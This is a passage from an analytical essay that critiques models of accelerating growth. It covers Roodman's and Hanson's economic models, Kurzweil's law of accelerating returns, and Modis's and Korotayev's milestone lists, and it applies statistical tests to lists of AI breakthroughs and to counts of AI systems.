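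Garfinkel also estimated B from the population data up to 1700 alone. The result lay between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range includes zero, so even if the figures were accurate, they would not rule out plain exponential growth before industry. He accepts that growth rose sharply in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a one-off transition explains this at least as well as hyperbolic growth over the long run. Foragers could hardly accumulate capital, farmers depended on plants and animals for energy, and industrial societies had fossil fuels and organised research, so each kind of society could plausibly have had its own range of possible growth rates.

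Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, whereas any B above zero leads to a singularity. He was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes. His model, fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a 10% chance of output as high as it was in 1820.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a long reply to Garfinkel, agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too poor to use. In his example, an error of a factor of two in the population of the Roman era could determine whether growth appears to have sped up. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate since 10,000 BC, it would have risen about 13,000-fold before AD 1. The usual estimates imply a rise of around fortyfold, so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold rise, close enough to the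 estimates that growth might not have sped up.

Christiano still preferred continuous acceleration, because three exponentials fit badly after 1500, where the data are best. They should have fit better than one hyperbola simply because they have more adjustable parameters. He also thought that the idea of separate revolutions came largely from the same historical folklore that Garfinkel distrusted. In Hanson's paper, the three modes had an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola. That comparison needs the same caution, because the modes used eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has at most three.

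The two sides also disagreed about what growth looks like up close. Christiano thought that people learn by doing, talk to one another and improve what they inherited, and that most industries have raised productivity fairly steadily for decades. Another commenter thought that industries usually rise quickly and then level off, and that the whole economy might consist of nested S-curves of very different sizes, with a few large ones accounting for most of the growth. Both patterns can produce the same totals, so we can't tell from the broad historical record which is right.

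The case for abrupt shifts between growth regimes would be stronger if there were a reason for many things to change at once. Christiano accepted such a reason for farming. Output is the food people find plus the food they grow, and growth picks up when the second part becomes large. He saw no similar reason for industry. Garfinkel listed seven differences between farming and industrial economies, but if these arose at different times, the change would have been gradual. Garfinkel answered that one change may have set off the next. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, for example, expanding trade raised English wages, and high wages together with cheap coal made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines.

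A single process can also produce a sudden take-off. Roodman simulated an economy in which technology, capital, population and skills all contribute to one another's growth, and ran it twice with starting values that differed by 0.3%. One economy sank into permanent poverty. The other barely changed for thousands of years and then grew explosively around 1800, because he had chosen its starting value to produce a take-off at that date. A sudden acceleration in the historical record is therefore weak evidence that a new regime began at that point.

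### Steady growth since the nineteenth century

The hyperbola fits the best data worst. Output per person in the United States has grown an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* puts growth in the leading economies at about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of acceleration. World output rose 37-fold in the twentieth century. With B at 0.55, its growth rate should have risen about sevenfold, from roughly 2% a year to 15%, but it was 3.7% between 2000 and 2019.

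Two centuries are a small fraction of twelve thousand years, but they contain several doublings of output, and on a hyperbola growth must be faster after each one. Recent growth already lags behind Roodman's curve. Extrapolating from the actual doubling between 2000 and 2019 with a B of 0.55 would put the explosion around 2060 instead of 2047.

Hanson's model has a similar problem. His three-mode version places the world in the middle of a long transition, so growth should still be rising. Its fitted values imply output growth of about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, and the plain sum implies about 2.4-fold, but output only doubled. A regime model can in principle accommodate steady growth, but Hanson's regimes did not correctly predict its rate.

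The usual explanation for why growth stopped accelerating is that people stopped turning extra income into extra children. According to Open Philanthropy, growth accelerated for millennia because labour, capital and technology all increased with output. When birth rates fell in the late nineteenth century, labour stopped increasing with output, and capital and technology alone were not enough to keep growth accelerating. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by his colleague Tom Davidson, adds that if new ideas become harder to find, even steady exponential growth requires an exponentially growing population. On this view, the same theory explains both the past acceleration and the steady growth of modern times, and growth could accelerate again if machines replaced workers, because labour would again increase with output.

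That is a better explanation of why growth stopped accelerating than of why it has been so steady. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet economic growth per person hardly changed. Roodman points out that standard models produce constant growth only because economists assume that something in them, usually technology or population, grows at a constant rate. He therefore doesn't rule out that the steady period is a temporary departure from the long acceleration. A comment on *Modeling the human trajectory*, his plain-language account of the work, argues instead that models of early growth normally stop working at some point, and that the failure of this one needs no special explanation.

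Growth within a regime may be linear rather than exponential. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, studied total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital, and found that it grows by a constant amount each year, so its percentage growth slows. For the distant past he finds a series of straight lines, with the yearly gain changing from one to the next. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found strong evidence for the additive model across countries and periods, even when their statistical procedure started by treating it as unlikely. If they are right, there are still regimes, but percentage growth slows within each one until the next begins.

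### Forecasting from so few transitions

Hanson's estimate of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next doubling time looks precise because his three past speed-ups happen to be similar. If the next one comes from the same distribution, the chance that it falls within their range is only one in two. If the growth of animal brains is not a real precedent for economic growth, there are just two past cases, and the chance drops to one in three. The estimate also depends on the formula. With the same data, the plain sum of exponentials gives doubling times from about 18 days to 4 years.

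Dates are even less reliable. When Hanson refitted his three modes using only data up to 1900, industry's doubling time barely changed, from 6.3 years to 6.4, but the date when industry would dominate moved from 2020 to 2060. The plain sum did better in this test, predicting 35-fold growth for the twentieth century. That is impressive, although industrial growth was already under way by 1900. Nobody has tested whether the model could have predicted industry from the farming era, and it could hardly have done so with only one earlier transition to go on.

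The model also doesn't establish that another mode will come. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess but sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow a pattern. Garfinkel leans towards an even less regular history, in which growth within each era was messy and only its upper limit changed. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes an "ignorance perspective", in which none of these models is trustworthy but another acceleration has some probability because growth has sped up before. This is a good reason not to rule out an acceleration, but it isn't a basis for estimating when one would happen or how fast the economy would grow.

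The regime model is more useful for recognizing the early stages of a transition. A new mode would first appear as a small part of the economy that kept growing at its own much faster rate. Hanson suggests that science may be an example. The number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, and at that time world output took about a century to double. But he warns that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them. Rapid growth in one sector is therefore weak evidence of a new mode until the sector is large enough to raise total growth.

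The three economic modes provide only two gaps to compare as evidence that breakthroughs arrive ever faster. Farming became dominant about two million years after hunting began, and industry followed about seven thousand years later. The second gap is almost three hundred times shorter, but the first begins where Hanson's data begin, and one ratio is not enough to establish whether later gaps would keep shrinking.

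## Kurzweil's argument that paradigm shifts come faster

Ray Kurzweil bases his case for acceleration on a list of transitions from the origin of life to the computer, a much longer list than the economic record provides. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he concludes that the gaps between paradigm shifts have been shrinking throughout and will keep shrinking.

### The premises

Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. His argument has four premises:

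1. Each method of solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, improves along an S-curve until it exhausts its potential.
2. When one method nears its limit, another takes over. Kurzweil counts five in computing, from electromechanical calculators to the chip.
3. Each stage supplies tools for building the next, as when engineers use computers to design better computers.
4. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on it, which speeds it up further.

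He concludes that the rate of paradigm shifts rises exponentially, and in 2001 he put its doubling time at about a decade.

The first two premises describe an ordinary stack of S-curves, which can grow exponentially even if the gaps between curves stay constant. The gaps can shrink only through better tools and more money, and only if the next problem isn't proportionally harder. Chip designers had better computers every year for half a century, yet the gaps between Burg and Ausubel's waves of chip density show no trend.

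Kurzweil also offers a small mathematical model. Computing power per dollar is proportional to W, the stock of knowledge about building computers. Knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing people do, which is spending, N, times computing power per dollar. So

dW/dt = c × N × W

where c is a constant. The percentage growth rate of knowledge is therefore c × N. If spending is constant, growth is exponential and does not accelerate in the strict sense, despite the feedback from better tools. If spending grows exponentially, the growth rate does too, which gives the double exponential that Kurzweil sees in the cost of computing. The model contains no paradigms at all, so it can't predict how often new ones will arrive.

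### What a doubling every decade implies

Kurzweil equates the rate of paradigm shifts with "the overall rate of technical progress". The two are equal only if every shift adds the same amount of progress.

His claim about frequency is at least definite enough to work out. If r shifts a year were arriving in 2000 and the rate doubles every ten years, the number of shifts in the next T years is

r × (10 / ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1)

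For the 25 years to 2025, this gives 67r shifts, as many as 67 years would bring at the pace of 2000. Kurzweil wrote that a shift took only a few years at that time. If that means three to five years, the formula gives 13 to 22 shifts by 2025, compared with five to eight at a constant pace. By 2025, shifts would come six to eleven months apart.

Kurzweil's figure is higher, at a century of progress in 25 years. One way to get exactly 100 is to apply the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade, so that the first ten years count double, the next ten fourfold and the last five eightfold. The same method gives about 20,000 years of progress for the whole twenty-first century, also his figure, while continuous doubling gives about 15,000.

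A more serious problem is that doubling every decade doesn't fit the past Kurzweil describes. A rate that doubles every decade rises about a thousandfold in a century, so a shift that took three to five years in 2000 would have taken three to five thousand years in 1900. Yet Kurzweil writes that by AD 1000 a shift already took only a century or two. Getting from that to a few years takes four to six doublings, so the rate could have been doubling every decade for about sixty years at most. He does call this the current rate and adds that the acceleration is itself speeding up. If so, his forecast for the twenty-first century extrapolates from a few recent decades, and the billions of years before them give it little support.

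The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, objects that the process soon becomes absurd. He takes doublings that last 14 years, then seven, then three and a half, and finds that after 15 of them, some 28 years later, a doubling takes about eight hours. This is a good objection to doubling times that keep halving, but it does not apply to a fixed doubling time of ten years, under which the rate rises less than sixfold in 25 years. In the 2001 essay Kurzweil accepts that growth rates stay finite, and he uses "singularity" to mean change too fast for unaided humans to follow.

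Others have objected that a smooth exponential has no special point where such a rupture could occur. Kurzweil, in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, replies that the effects can be abrupt even if the growth is not. Few people noticed when the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, but the same eightfold growth from 10 million to 80 million was transformative. This is a fair point about the consequences of growth, but it has no bearing on whether new paradigms are arriving faster.

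### How the milestone plot works

The best-known evidence for the law is a chart that Kurzweil called "Countdown to Singularity" in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Each point represents a milestone, with the horizontal axis showing how many years ago it happened and the vertical axis showing how many years passed before the next one. One of the lists he used puts the wheel and writing 4,907 years before 2000, and classical Greece and the Buddha 2,437 years before, so the point for the wheel is at 4,907 on the horizontal axis and 2,470 on the vertical. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

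A list produces such a line whenever each milestone is a fixed number of times as recent as the one before. If the milestones lie 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, the gaps between them are 500, 250 and 125 years, always half the age of the earlier milestone. In general, if each date is k times as recent as the last, a milestone x years ago has a gap of

x × (1 − 1/k)

after it. The gap is a constant share of x, which on logarithmic axes is a straight line.

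This spacing can result from a real acceleration in history or from the way the list's author chose events. In a world where one equally important event happens every year, nothing is accelerating. But a chronicler who picks one event from between one and two years ago, one from between two and four, one from between four and eight, and so on will still get a roughly straight line on the plot. People often recount the past this way, giving one chapter to the last few decades and another to the whole Stone Age.

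The axes also make any other pattern unlikely. The next milestone on the list can't lie in the future, so the gap after a milestone can't be longer than that milestone's age, and no point can lie above the diagonal. A point could fall far below the diagonal only if the list included two ancient events close together, and compilers usually merge such events into a single entry, such as "the Cambrian explosion".

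Kurzweil took much of his data from Theodore Modis, the physicist who studied errors in fitted S-curves. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) describes how he compiled the data. He gathered 302 dates from 15 timelines, sorted them into time bins that grow wider the further back they go, and turned each cluster into one "canonical" milestone, which gave 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the internet. On average, each is about 2.2 times closer to the present than the one before. Looking for one cluster per bin tends to produce this kind of spacing, because the bins widen steadily into the past.

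### Lanier's objection and the independent lists

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re*, asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the curves he wanted. A pessimist could list Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. Someone in the 1960s could have plotted American independence, the Civil War, women's suffrage and civil rights, and concluded that moral progress was heading for a singularity around 1969. Lanier accepted that many processes grow exponentially for a time, as dinosaurs probably did in their race to become bigger. But he saw many separate, limited races rather than Kurzweil's single process converging on one date.

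Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, answered that adding more points only makes the trends clearer. He asked whether Lanier really thought that some calculating device from 1901 offered better value than those of 2001. This is a strong reply for the cost of computing, because a newly discovered machine adds a point without moving the others. On the milestone plot, however, a newly added event splits an existing gap in two, so adding enough ancient events would flatten the whole trend.

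The later plots were a better answer because they used lists of events that other people had chosen. Modis's sources included the astronomer Carl Sagan's calendar of the universe, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. Their agreement makes it unlikely that Kurzweil invented the pattern. But the compilers could all share a bias, and Modis reports that only 12 of the 15 lists were independent. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer sent a list without dates, which Modis added himself, and another list consisted of Modis's own guesses. Only Sagan's dated timeline covered the whole period, so most of the pattern comes from joining specialists' lists end to end.

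### Modis's bell curve

Modis drew the opposite conclusion from his data. He defines a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and he assumes that all his milestones are equally important. The change each one introduces is therefore inversely proportional to the gap that follows it, so he could not have found that breakthroughs were becoming more frequent but smaller.

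Modis fitted an exponential and a bell-shaped curve to these values, plotting them against each milestone's position in the list instead of its date. The bell curve describes the growth rate of a logistic and implies that change peaks and then declines. The two curves fitted about equally well except at the last point. The exponential implied a gap of about 29 years after the 1950 cluster, which contains the transistor, nuclear energy and the structure of DNA, but the internet came 45 years later. Modis called the bell curve's better fit a weak argument. He put the peak in the 1990s.

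Modis's theoretical reason for expecting a bell-shaped curve comes from physics. Cream poured into coffee is simple to describe at first, most complex when partly mixed, and simple again once fully stirred. He thinks societies may follow the same course. But he concedes that the link he draws between complexity and disorder does not hold in general, and the analogy does not indicate when the peak would come.

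The forecasts made a better test because the two curves diverge sharply after 2000. The exponential predicted milestones in about 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the bell curve predicted none until 2033. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2020) dated the first of these milestones to 2008 and reported that the first three had not appeared. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) counted five missing milestones and took this as confirmation that change was slowing.

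### Whether the test was fair

Modis deserves credit for publishing dated forecasts and returning to them twenty years later, which few people in this debate have done. But the curve that failed differs from Kurzweil's law because it is exponential in the milestone's number rather than in time. Each gap between milestones is about half the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite time. On that curve, milestones would arrive every six days by 2022, and change would become infinite within another year. Its failure is evidence against a singularity in the early 2020s, but it doesn't settle whether the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade.

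The result also depended on Modis's opinion of what had happened. A supporter of the exponential could have proposed the smartphone for 2008 and CRISPR gene editing for 2015, and there was no agreed rule for deciding whether they qualified. Modis rejected such candidates because he thought nothing had matched the internet or nuclear energy. He maintains that people recognise the greatest milestones at once, or even in advance.

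AI is hard to reconcile with that view. In his 2012 chapter, Modis saw no obvious candidate for the next milestone, and AlexNet appeared that same year. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, when he judges that society began to feel its effects. That is ten years earlier than the bell curve predicts. Dating it to AlexNet would make it three years later than the exponential's first predicted milestone and 21 years earlier than the bell curve's. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, widens the AI milestone to include big data and social media, although he had earlier doubted that Facebook belonged on such a list.

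The new milestone also changed the fit. Modis now uses 14 milestones from human history, drawn from 128 suggestions, including 25 from ChatGPT that he checked and edited. The gap between the internet and AI is 28 years, the shortest on the list. The peak has moved from the internet to a point between the internet and AI, so it remains close to the present, as fitted inflection points often do. The revised curve puts the next milestone at 2050–2052, after a gap about as long as the last one, and the following milestone at 2085–2092. The slowdown will therefore be hard to see for decades, though a universally accepted milestone in the 2030s would be strong evidence against it.

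Modis considers whether the acceleration is only perceived, because people remember recent events better. He replies that the greatest milestones are hard to forget, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six since the Renaissance, a period too short for anyone to have lost track of one. But those six milestones provide only five gaps, and his curve has three adjustable numbers. He also notes that the yearly increase in world population peaked in 1997, about 25 years before his complexity curve, which is roughly the time a newborn takes to grow up and contribute. The shrinking increase is a plausible cause of a slowdown, though he does not claim to have proved it. But on the usual theory that more people have more ideas, the number of people matters, not its yearly increase, and that number is still rising.

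In a fairer test, researchers would decide in advance who compiles the list, how many events the compilers may name per century, and how many years they must wait before judging an event's importance.

### Korotayev's hyperbola

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted Modis's original milestones as Kurzweil had used them, leaving out the Big Bang. He found that the pattern Kurzweil calls exponential is hyperbolic. With t as the calendar year, the number of milestones per year is

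2.054 / (2029 − t)

Each gap therefore takes up about half the time remaining until 2029. The formula gives roughly one milestone per century around 1829 and one per millennium around AD 29. Its R² of 0.999 overstates how closely it fits, because the data span so many powers of ten that even large errors barely lower the figure. Individual gaps take up between a third and three-quarters of the time remaining.

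Korotayev's best evidence is a second list, which the physicist Alexander Panov compiled in Moscow, mostly from Russian sources, without knowing of Modis's work. Panov's list has 20 entries and Kurzweil's version of Modis's list has 27, and only one entry has nearly the same name and date on both. Yet Panov's list gives almost the same formula, with a singularity in 2027. Korotayev takes this as a sign that a real regularity governs the history of life and society.

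The comparison can also be read as evidence that both compilers tended to pick more events from times closer to their own. If history really had accelerated through a series of great turning points, two careful compilers should have found many of the same ones. A shared habit of selection would produce lists that differ over the events but agree on the spacing. It would also explain why both singularities fall so close to the present, since the compilers worked around the year 2000 and the gaps between events shrink as the lists become more detailed. The date of the singularity depends on a handful of recent milestones, because moving it by thirty years changes the time between it and any event more than two thousand years old by less than 2%.

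The models make very different predictions for the first quarter of this century.

| Model | New milestones or shifts, 2000–2025 |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil, rate doubling every decade | 13 to 22 |
| Modis's exponential | five by 2021, then infinitely many |
| Korotayev's hyperbola | about four |
| Modis's original bell curve | none |

Modis's own count is one. The rows are only loosely comparable, because Kurzweil's paradigm shifts include much smaller events than the milestones on the other lists. Korotayev does not expect the hyperbola to continue either, and interprets the date as an inflection point after which the pace will gradually slow. This is his judgement, because the fitted curve has no inflection point.

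### Huebner's count of innovations per head

In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner used a very different list, of some 7,200 events from a published history of science and technology. He divided the number of events in each period by world population and found that innovation per head peaked in 1873 and then declined. By 2005 it had fallen to about seven innovations a year per billion people, the same as in 1600. American patents per head peaked in 1915.

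Kurzweil objected that the list was an arbitrary and baseless measure of innovation. The futurist John Smart argued that much recent innovation takes place inside machines and software, where people no longer notice it as a separate event. Both objections have merit. A historian writing in 2004 could not yet know which recent inventions would matter, and patent counts depend on law and business practice as well as on invention. But Kurzweil's objection applies equally to his own milestones, which are far fewer and depend even more on the choices of whoever compiled them.

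Huebner's result is also compatible with innovations arriving more often. The world had about twelve times as many people in 2005 as in 1600, so the same rate per person means about twelve times as many innovations a year. His figures suggest that the average person contributes less than in the nineteenth century. Dividing by population is the right way to study that change in productivity, but estimating how soon the next breakthrough will come requires the total number of innovations per year.

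## Counting breakthroughs in AI

A dated list of AI breakthroughs makes it possible to test whether they are coming faster. Scott Alexander's list, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, includes two early landmarks and four breakthroughs since 2010. He wanted to estimate how long the next breakthrough might take, not to prove an acceleration, so he had no obvious reason to choose breakthroughs that made the gaps between them shrink.

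| Landmark | Year | Years since the last |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1950s | – |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 1967 | about 12 |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 43 |
| Transformer and large language model | 2017 | 7 |
| Human feedback and chatbots | 2022 | 5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2024 | 2 |

A multi-layer perceptron is a network with at least one layer of artificial neurons between its input and output. The first gap is based on an assumed date of 1955 for neural networks.

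The last four gaps run from longest to shortest. If every order were equally likely, this would happen one time in 24. But the first gap breaks the pattern, and a probability calculated after noticing a pattern tends to be small, so a fairer test uses all the dates.

### The Laplace test

Reliability engineers use the Laplace test to check whether a machine is breaking down more and more often. It compares the events with a Poisson process whose rate is constant. Each event is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the period, so the average date should be near the middle. An average date well past the middle suggests that the events have become more frequent. The formula is

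U = (m − T/2) / (T / √(12n))

Here T is the length of the period, n is the number of events, and m is the average time from the start of the period to an event. The numerator is how far that average falls past the middle of the period. The denominator is the average's standard deviation, which is roughly how far it would stray from the middle by chance.

If the period for Alexander's list runs from 1950 to 2026, T is 76 years. The six landmarks come 5, 17, 60, 67, 72 and 74 years after the start, an average of 49.2 years. That is 11.2 years past the middle of the period, which is at 38 years. The standard deviation is 76 / √72, or about 9.0 years. Dividing 11.2 by 9.0 gives a U of 1.25.

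If the rate were constant, U would be at least this high about 11% of the time. Researchers usually want that probability to be below 5%, which requires a U above 1.645. The list therefore suggests acceleration, but not strongly enough to rule out chance. The first date is uncertain, but any year in the 1950s gives a probability between 9% and 12%.

Six events are also too few to exclude an acceleration. If the rate of breakthroughs had doubled every twenty years since 1950, the test would detect it only about half the time. The test can, however, exclude a doubling every ten years, which was Kurzweil's figure for technology in general around 2001. At that pace, only about one landmark in sixty should date from before 1970, but two of Alexander's six do, and a U as low as 1.25 would have a probability of about 2%.

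The test assumes that breakthroughs are independent, but the ones counted here are not. The transformer made today's chatbots possible, and reasoning models build on both. One important discovery can therefore lead to a cluster of others, and a cluster near the end of the period raises U even if the long-run rate has not changed.

### Small changes to the list

Alexander lists nothing between 1967 and 2010, but Jin and colleagues credit those years with methods that today's systems still depend on. One is backpropagation, usually dated to 1986, which calculates how much each connection in a network contributed to an error. Another is long short-term memory (LSTM), usually dated to 1997, a network design that can retain information over long sequences.

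The last two entries could reasonably count as one, since both use rewards to train an existing language model further. One could equally split the 2017 entry, because the transformer is a network design and large language models came from training it on an enormous scale. Jin and colleagues date the rise of large language models to 2020.

| Version of the list | Events | U | Probability at a constant rate |
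|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 6 | 1.25 | 11% |
| Backpropagation and LSTM added | 8 | 1.19 | 12% |
| Last two entries merged, dated 2022 | 5 | 0.63 | 26% |
| Both of these changes | 7 | 0.65 | 26% |
| Transformer (2017) and large language model (2020) separated | 7 | 1.71 | 4% |
| Period begins with the first landmark, in 1955 | 5 | 1.91 | 3% |

Adding backpropagation and LSTM hardly affects U, because they fall close to the middle of the period, but it shortens the longest gap from 43 years to 19. Merging the last two entries removes most of the evidence for acceleration. The result becomes significant if the transformer is split from the language model, or if the period starts at the first landmark, which leaves five events in 71 years. All these choices are defensible, and an analyst who knew the results in advance could pick whichever supported the preferred conclusion.

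### Why recent years look crowded

Lists of AI breakthroughs, like Kurzweil's list of milestones, may describe recent events in more detail than old ones. *Towards a periodicization of AI history*, an online timeline modelled on the periods of human history, includes a note that the periods get shorter towards the present, "as with history". Its first period runs from the Jewish legend of the golem to the 1930s. Alexander's first entry likewise covers a decade, while his last two are separate training methods that became prominent two years apart. His 2010 entry combines faster chips, larger training datasets and several techniques for training deep networks, any of which might have had its own entry if it were more recent.

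A more detailed list might still show a genuine acceleration if it were equally detailed for all periods, because far more people work on AI now than in the 1960s and they probably produce more advances of every size. But a list of large advances from the past and smaller ones from the present would show an acceleration even if advances of each size arrived at a constant rate.

The importance of recent entries is also less certain. Some methods that seem revolutionary after two years eventually turn out to be minor, and compilers may then drop them. Recent entries have not yet been through this filtering, as older ones have, so a list may include too many of them. A compiler in 2026 may also overlook a recent paper that will be widely considered a breakthrough by 2036.

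Dates can bias a list too, because compilers often date an idea by its first great success. Alexander dates learning from human feedback to 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, but researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a version of the method in June 2017, the same month as the transformer. He dates reasoning to 2024, but Google researchers reported in January 2022 that language models gave better answers when prompts led them to write out their steps. With these earlier dates, U falls from 1.25 to 1.12. The gaps between particular breakthroughs change more. The gap between the transformer and human feedback shrinks from five years to nothing, while the gap between human feedback and reasoning grows from two years to five.

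Alexander set out to list only the ancestors of today's language models, which leaves out breakthroughs in other kinds of AI. During the 43-year gap in his list, researchers built expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained from human specialists, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. Someone listing the ancestors of expert systems in 1985 would probably have found the most entries in the most recent decades. If a different method replaces language models, a list of that method's ancestors may have fewer entries from the 2020s and more from the 1990s.

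### More discoveries, less progress

Breakthroughs can become more frequent while progress slows. A comment on *Question 5 the timeline hyperparameter*, a LessWrong post about predicting when advanced AI will arrive, illustrates this with invented numbers. The first discovery comes at time 1, and later ones follow after gaps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The first adds one unit of knowledge, and each later one adds half as much as the one before.

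| Discovery | Time | Gap before it | Knowledge added | Knowledge per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.33 | 0.250 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.28 | 0.20 | 0.063 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 2.45 | 0.17 | 0.031 | 0.19 |

The last column divides the knowledge that each discovery adds by the length of the gap before it. This rate falls with every discovery after the second. The number of discoveries grows roughly exponentially, because the time taken to reach the nth discovery, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, is close to the natural logarithm of n plus 0.58, but total knowledge never exceeds two units.

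Suppose a historian counts any discovery worth at least a sixteenth of a unit as a breakthrough. At time 2.4, the historian has counted five breakthroughs, each gap shorter than the last, which looks like clear evidence of acceleration. The sixth discovery is too small to qualify, so the series seems to stop. The historian can conclude that progress has plateaued, or lower the threshold to a thirty-second of a unit and draw a new chart that still shows acceleration. Either way, the historian misses that progress had been slowing since the third discovery.

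The post's author replied that an eighth or a sixteenth of a unit hardly deserves to be called a breakthrough. The commenter agreed that such steps eventually become too small, but pointed out that the trend looks sound until they do. The problem is harder to notice if each discovery adds 99% as much as the last, because nobody will object to counting the next one. The commenter thought the same difficulties would then arise more gradually. They would, but much later, because with the same shrinking gaps, knowledge would grow faster and faster until about the hundredth discovery and only then begin to slow. A rising count can therefore accompany real acceleration for a long time if each advance is only slightly smaller than the last, so a test of progress needs an estimate of each advance's size as well as its date.

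### Longer lists

A longer list of breakthroughs gives a statistical test more data. The European Commission's *AI History Timeline* is a public dataset of selected breakthroughs since 1950, classified by field. But its selection was "inspired by sources available online", so it probably shares many of the biases of earlier lists, and agreement with them would not be independent evidence.

The Median Group, a small research organisation, took a more systematic approach by assembling a dataset of major technical insights in the history of AI and who discovered each. According to *More Insight Timelines*, a forum post, the 2018 dataset covers the insights that current AI requires and goes back to China's Han dynasty, some two thousand years ago. Any list covering so long a period will almost certainly show a rising rate of insights, because electronic computers have existed for less than a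 tenth of that time.

The group defined insights as fundamental advances in understanding that improve what a system can do without using more resources. This rule is useful for separating new ideas from increases in resources, but it is hard to apply to recent AI. Reasoning models perform better partly because they spend more computing power on each answer, so someone applying the rule strictly might leave them out. Removing them from Alexander's list lowers U to 0.63, the same value as merging them with human feedback. The rule also doesn't determine how detailed a list should be, and *More Insight Timelines* suggests that such lists should include judgements of each insight's relative importance.

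The Median Group also built a forecasting model on its dataset. The user guesses what percentage of the necessary discoveries people have already made, and the model calculates how long the rest will take. The result depends heavily on that guess and on whether the rate of discovery is rising. In a simplified example where the relevant discoveries began in 1950 and half had been made by 2026, the other half would take another 76 years at a constant rate, but only 19 if the rate had doubled every twenty years and continued to do so. If only a tenth had been made, the rest would take 684 years at the constant rate and about 65 at the rising one. The percentage can't be calculated from a list of past discoveries alone, because it also depends on how many remain.

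### Three waves of AI systems

Jin and colleagues counted systems instead of ideas. They took the cumulative number of famous AI systems for each year from 1950 to 2023 from the website Our World in Data and fitted a sum of three logistic curves to it. The table gives their results and the peak rate each curve implies.

| Wave | Midpoint | Ceiling (number of systems) | Peak rate (systems per year) |
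|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1957 | 15 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1993 | 63 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2024 | 1,665 | 96 |

They concluded that AI was developing fastest around 2024 and that the current wave would fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental innovation appeared. Their count is cumulative and can't fall, so fading means fewer new systems each year. By 2040 their curve would rise by about ten systems a year, a tenth of its peak rate.

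The data stop just before the fitted peak. In 2023 the third curve had reached only about 42% of its ceiling, and Modis recommends at least half for a reasonably reliable fit. Jin and colleagues derive the 2040 end date from the curve's midpoint and width, so any error in either carries over to the date. They count a wave as finished two standard deviations after its midpoint, when a logistic curve has reached 97% of its ceiling. Their 95% confidence bands use a formula for fitting a straight line, which does not include uncertainty about the ceiling.

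They also fitted separate curves to systems from universities, from companies and from collaborations between the two, and the results show how large that uncertainty is. In 2023 these curves add up to about 768 systems, almost the same as the 771 in the overall fit. But growth in the three groups peaks in 2017, 2022 and 2021, so their combined growth should already have been slowing by 2023, when the overall curve was still speeding up. Between 2023 and 2040, the separate curves would add about 480 systems in total, while the overall curve would add about 930, nearly twice as many.

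Jin and colleagues compared their model with four others. A single exponential fitted much worse, which shows that one growth rate cannot describe the whole period since 1950. They took this as strong evidence against the view that AI will keep growing exponentially, but it does not exclude exponential growth in the current wave. The closest rival was the log-periodic power law, which finance researchers use to model market bubbles. On a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, it got 168.88 against 168.55 for the three-wave model. That difference is negligible, although the three-wave model had a much smaller average percentage error, 3% against 15%. The rival formula usually describes growth that speeds up towards a finite date, so such a curve can fit the total almost as well as one that levels off.

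As a check, Jin and colleagues fitted logistic curves to the number of AI-related papers in an online archive from 2008 to 2023. The overall midpoint, when growth is fastest, was again close to the end of 2024. They took this as confirmation, but both series end in 2023, and fitted midpoints often fall near the end of the data. The results for individual fields also raise doubts. The midpoint for papers on language is in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT brought a rush of new interest in the subject.

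### What the counts measure

A count of famous systems measures activity more directly than breakthroughs. If ten companies use the same new method, they may add ten systems to the total, while the discovery of the method adds one at most. Successive versions of a successful model can each add another. The 96 systems counted for 2024 therefore don't represent 96 breakthroughs. The count also depends on how much attention AI gets, because it includes only well-known systems. A count of papers depends heavily on the number of researchers and how often they publish.

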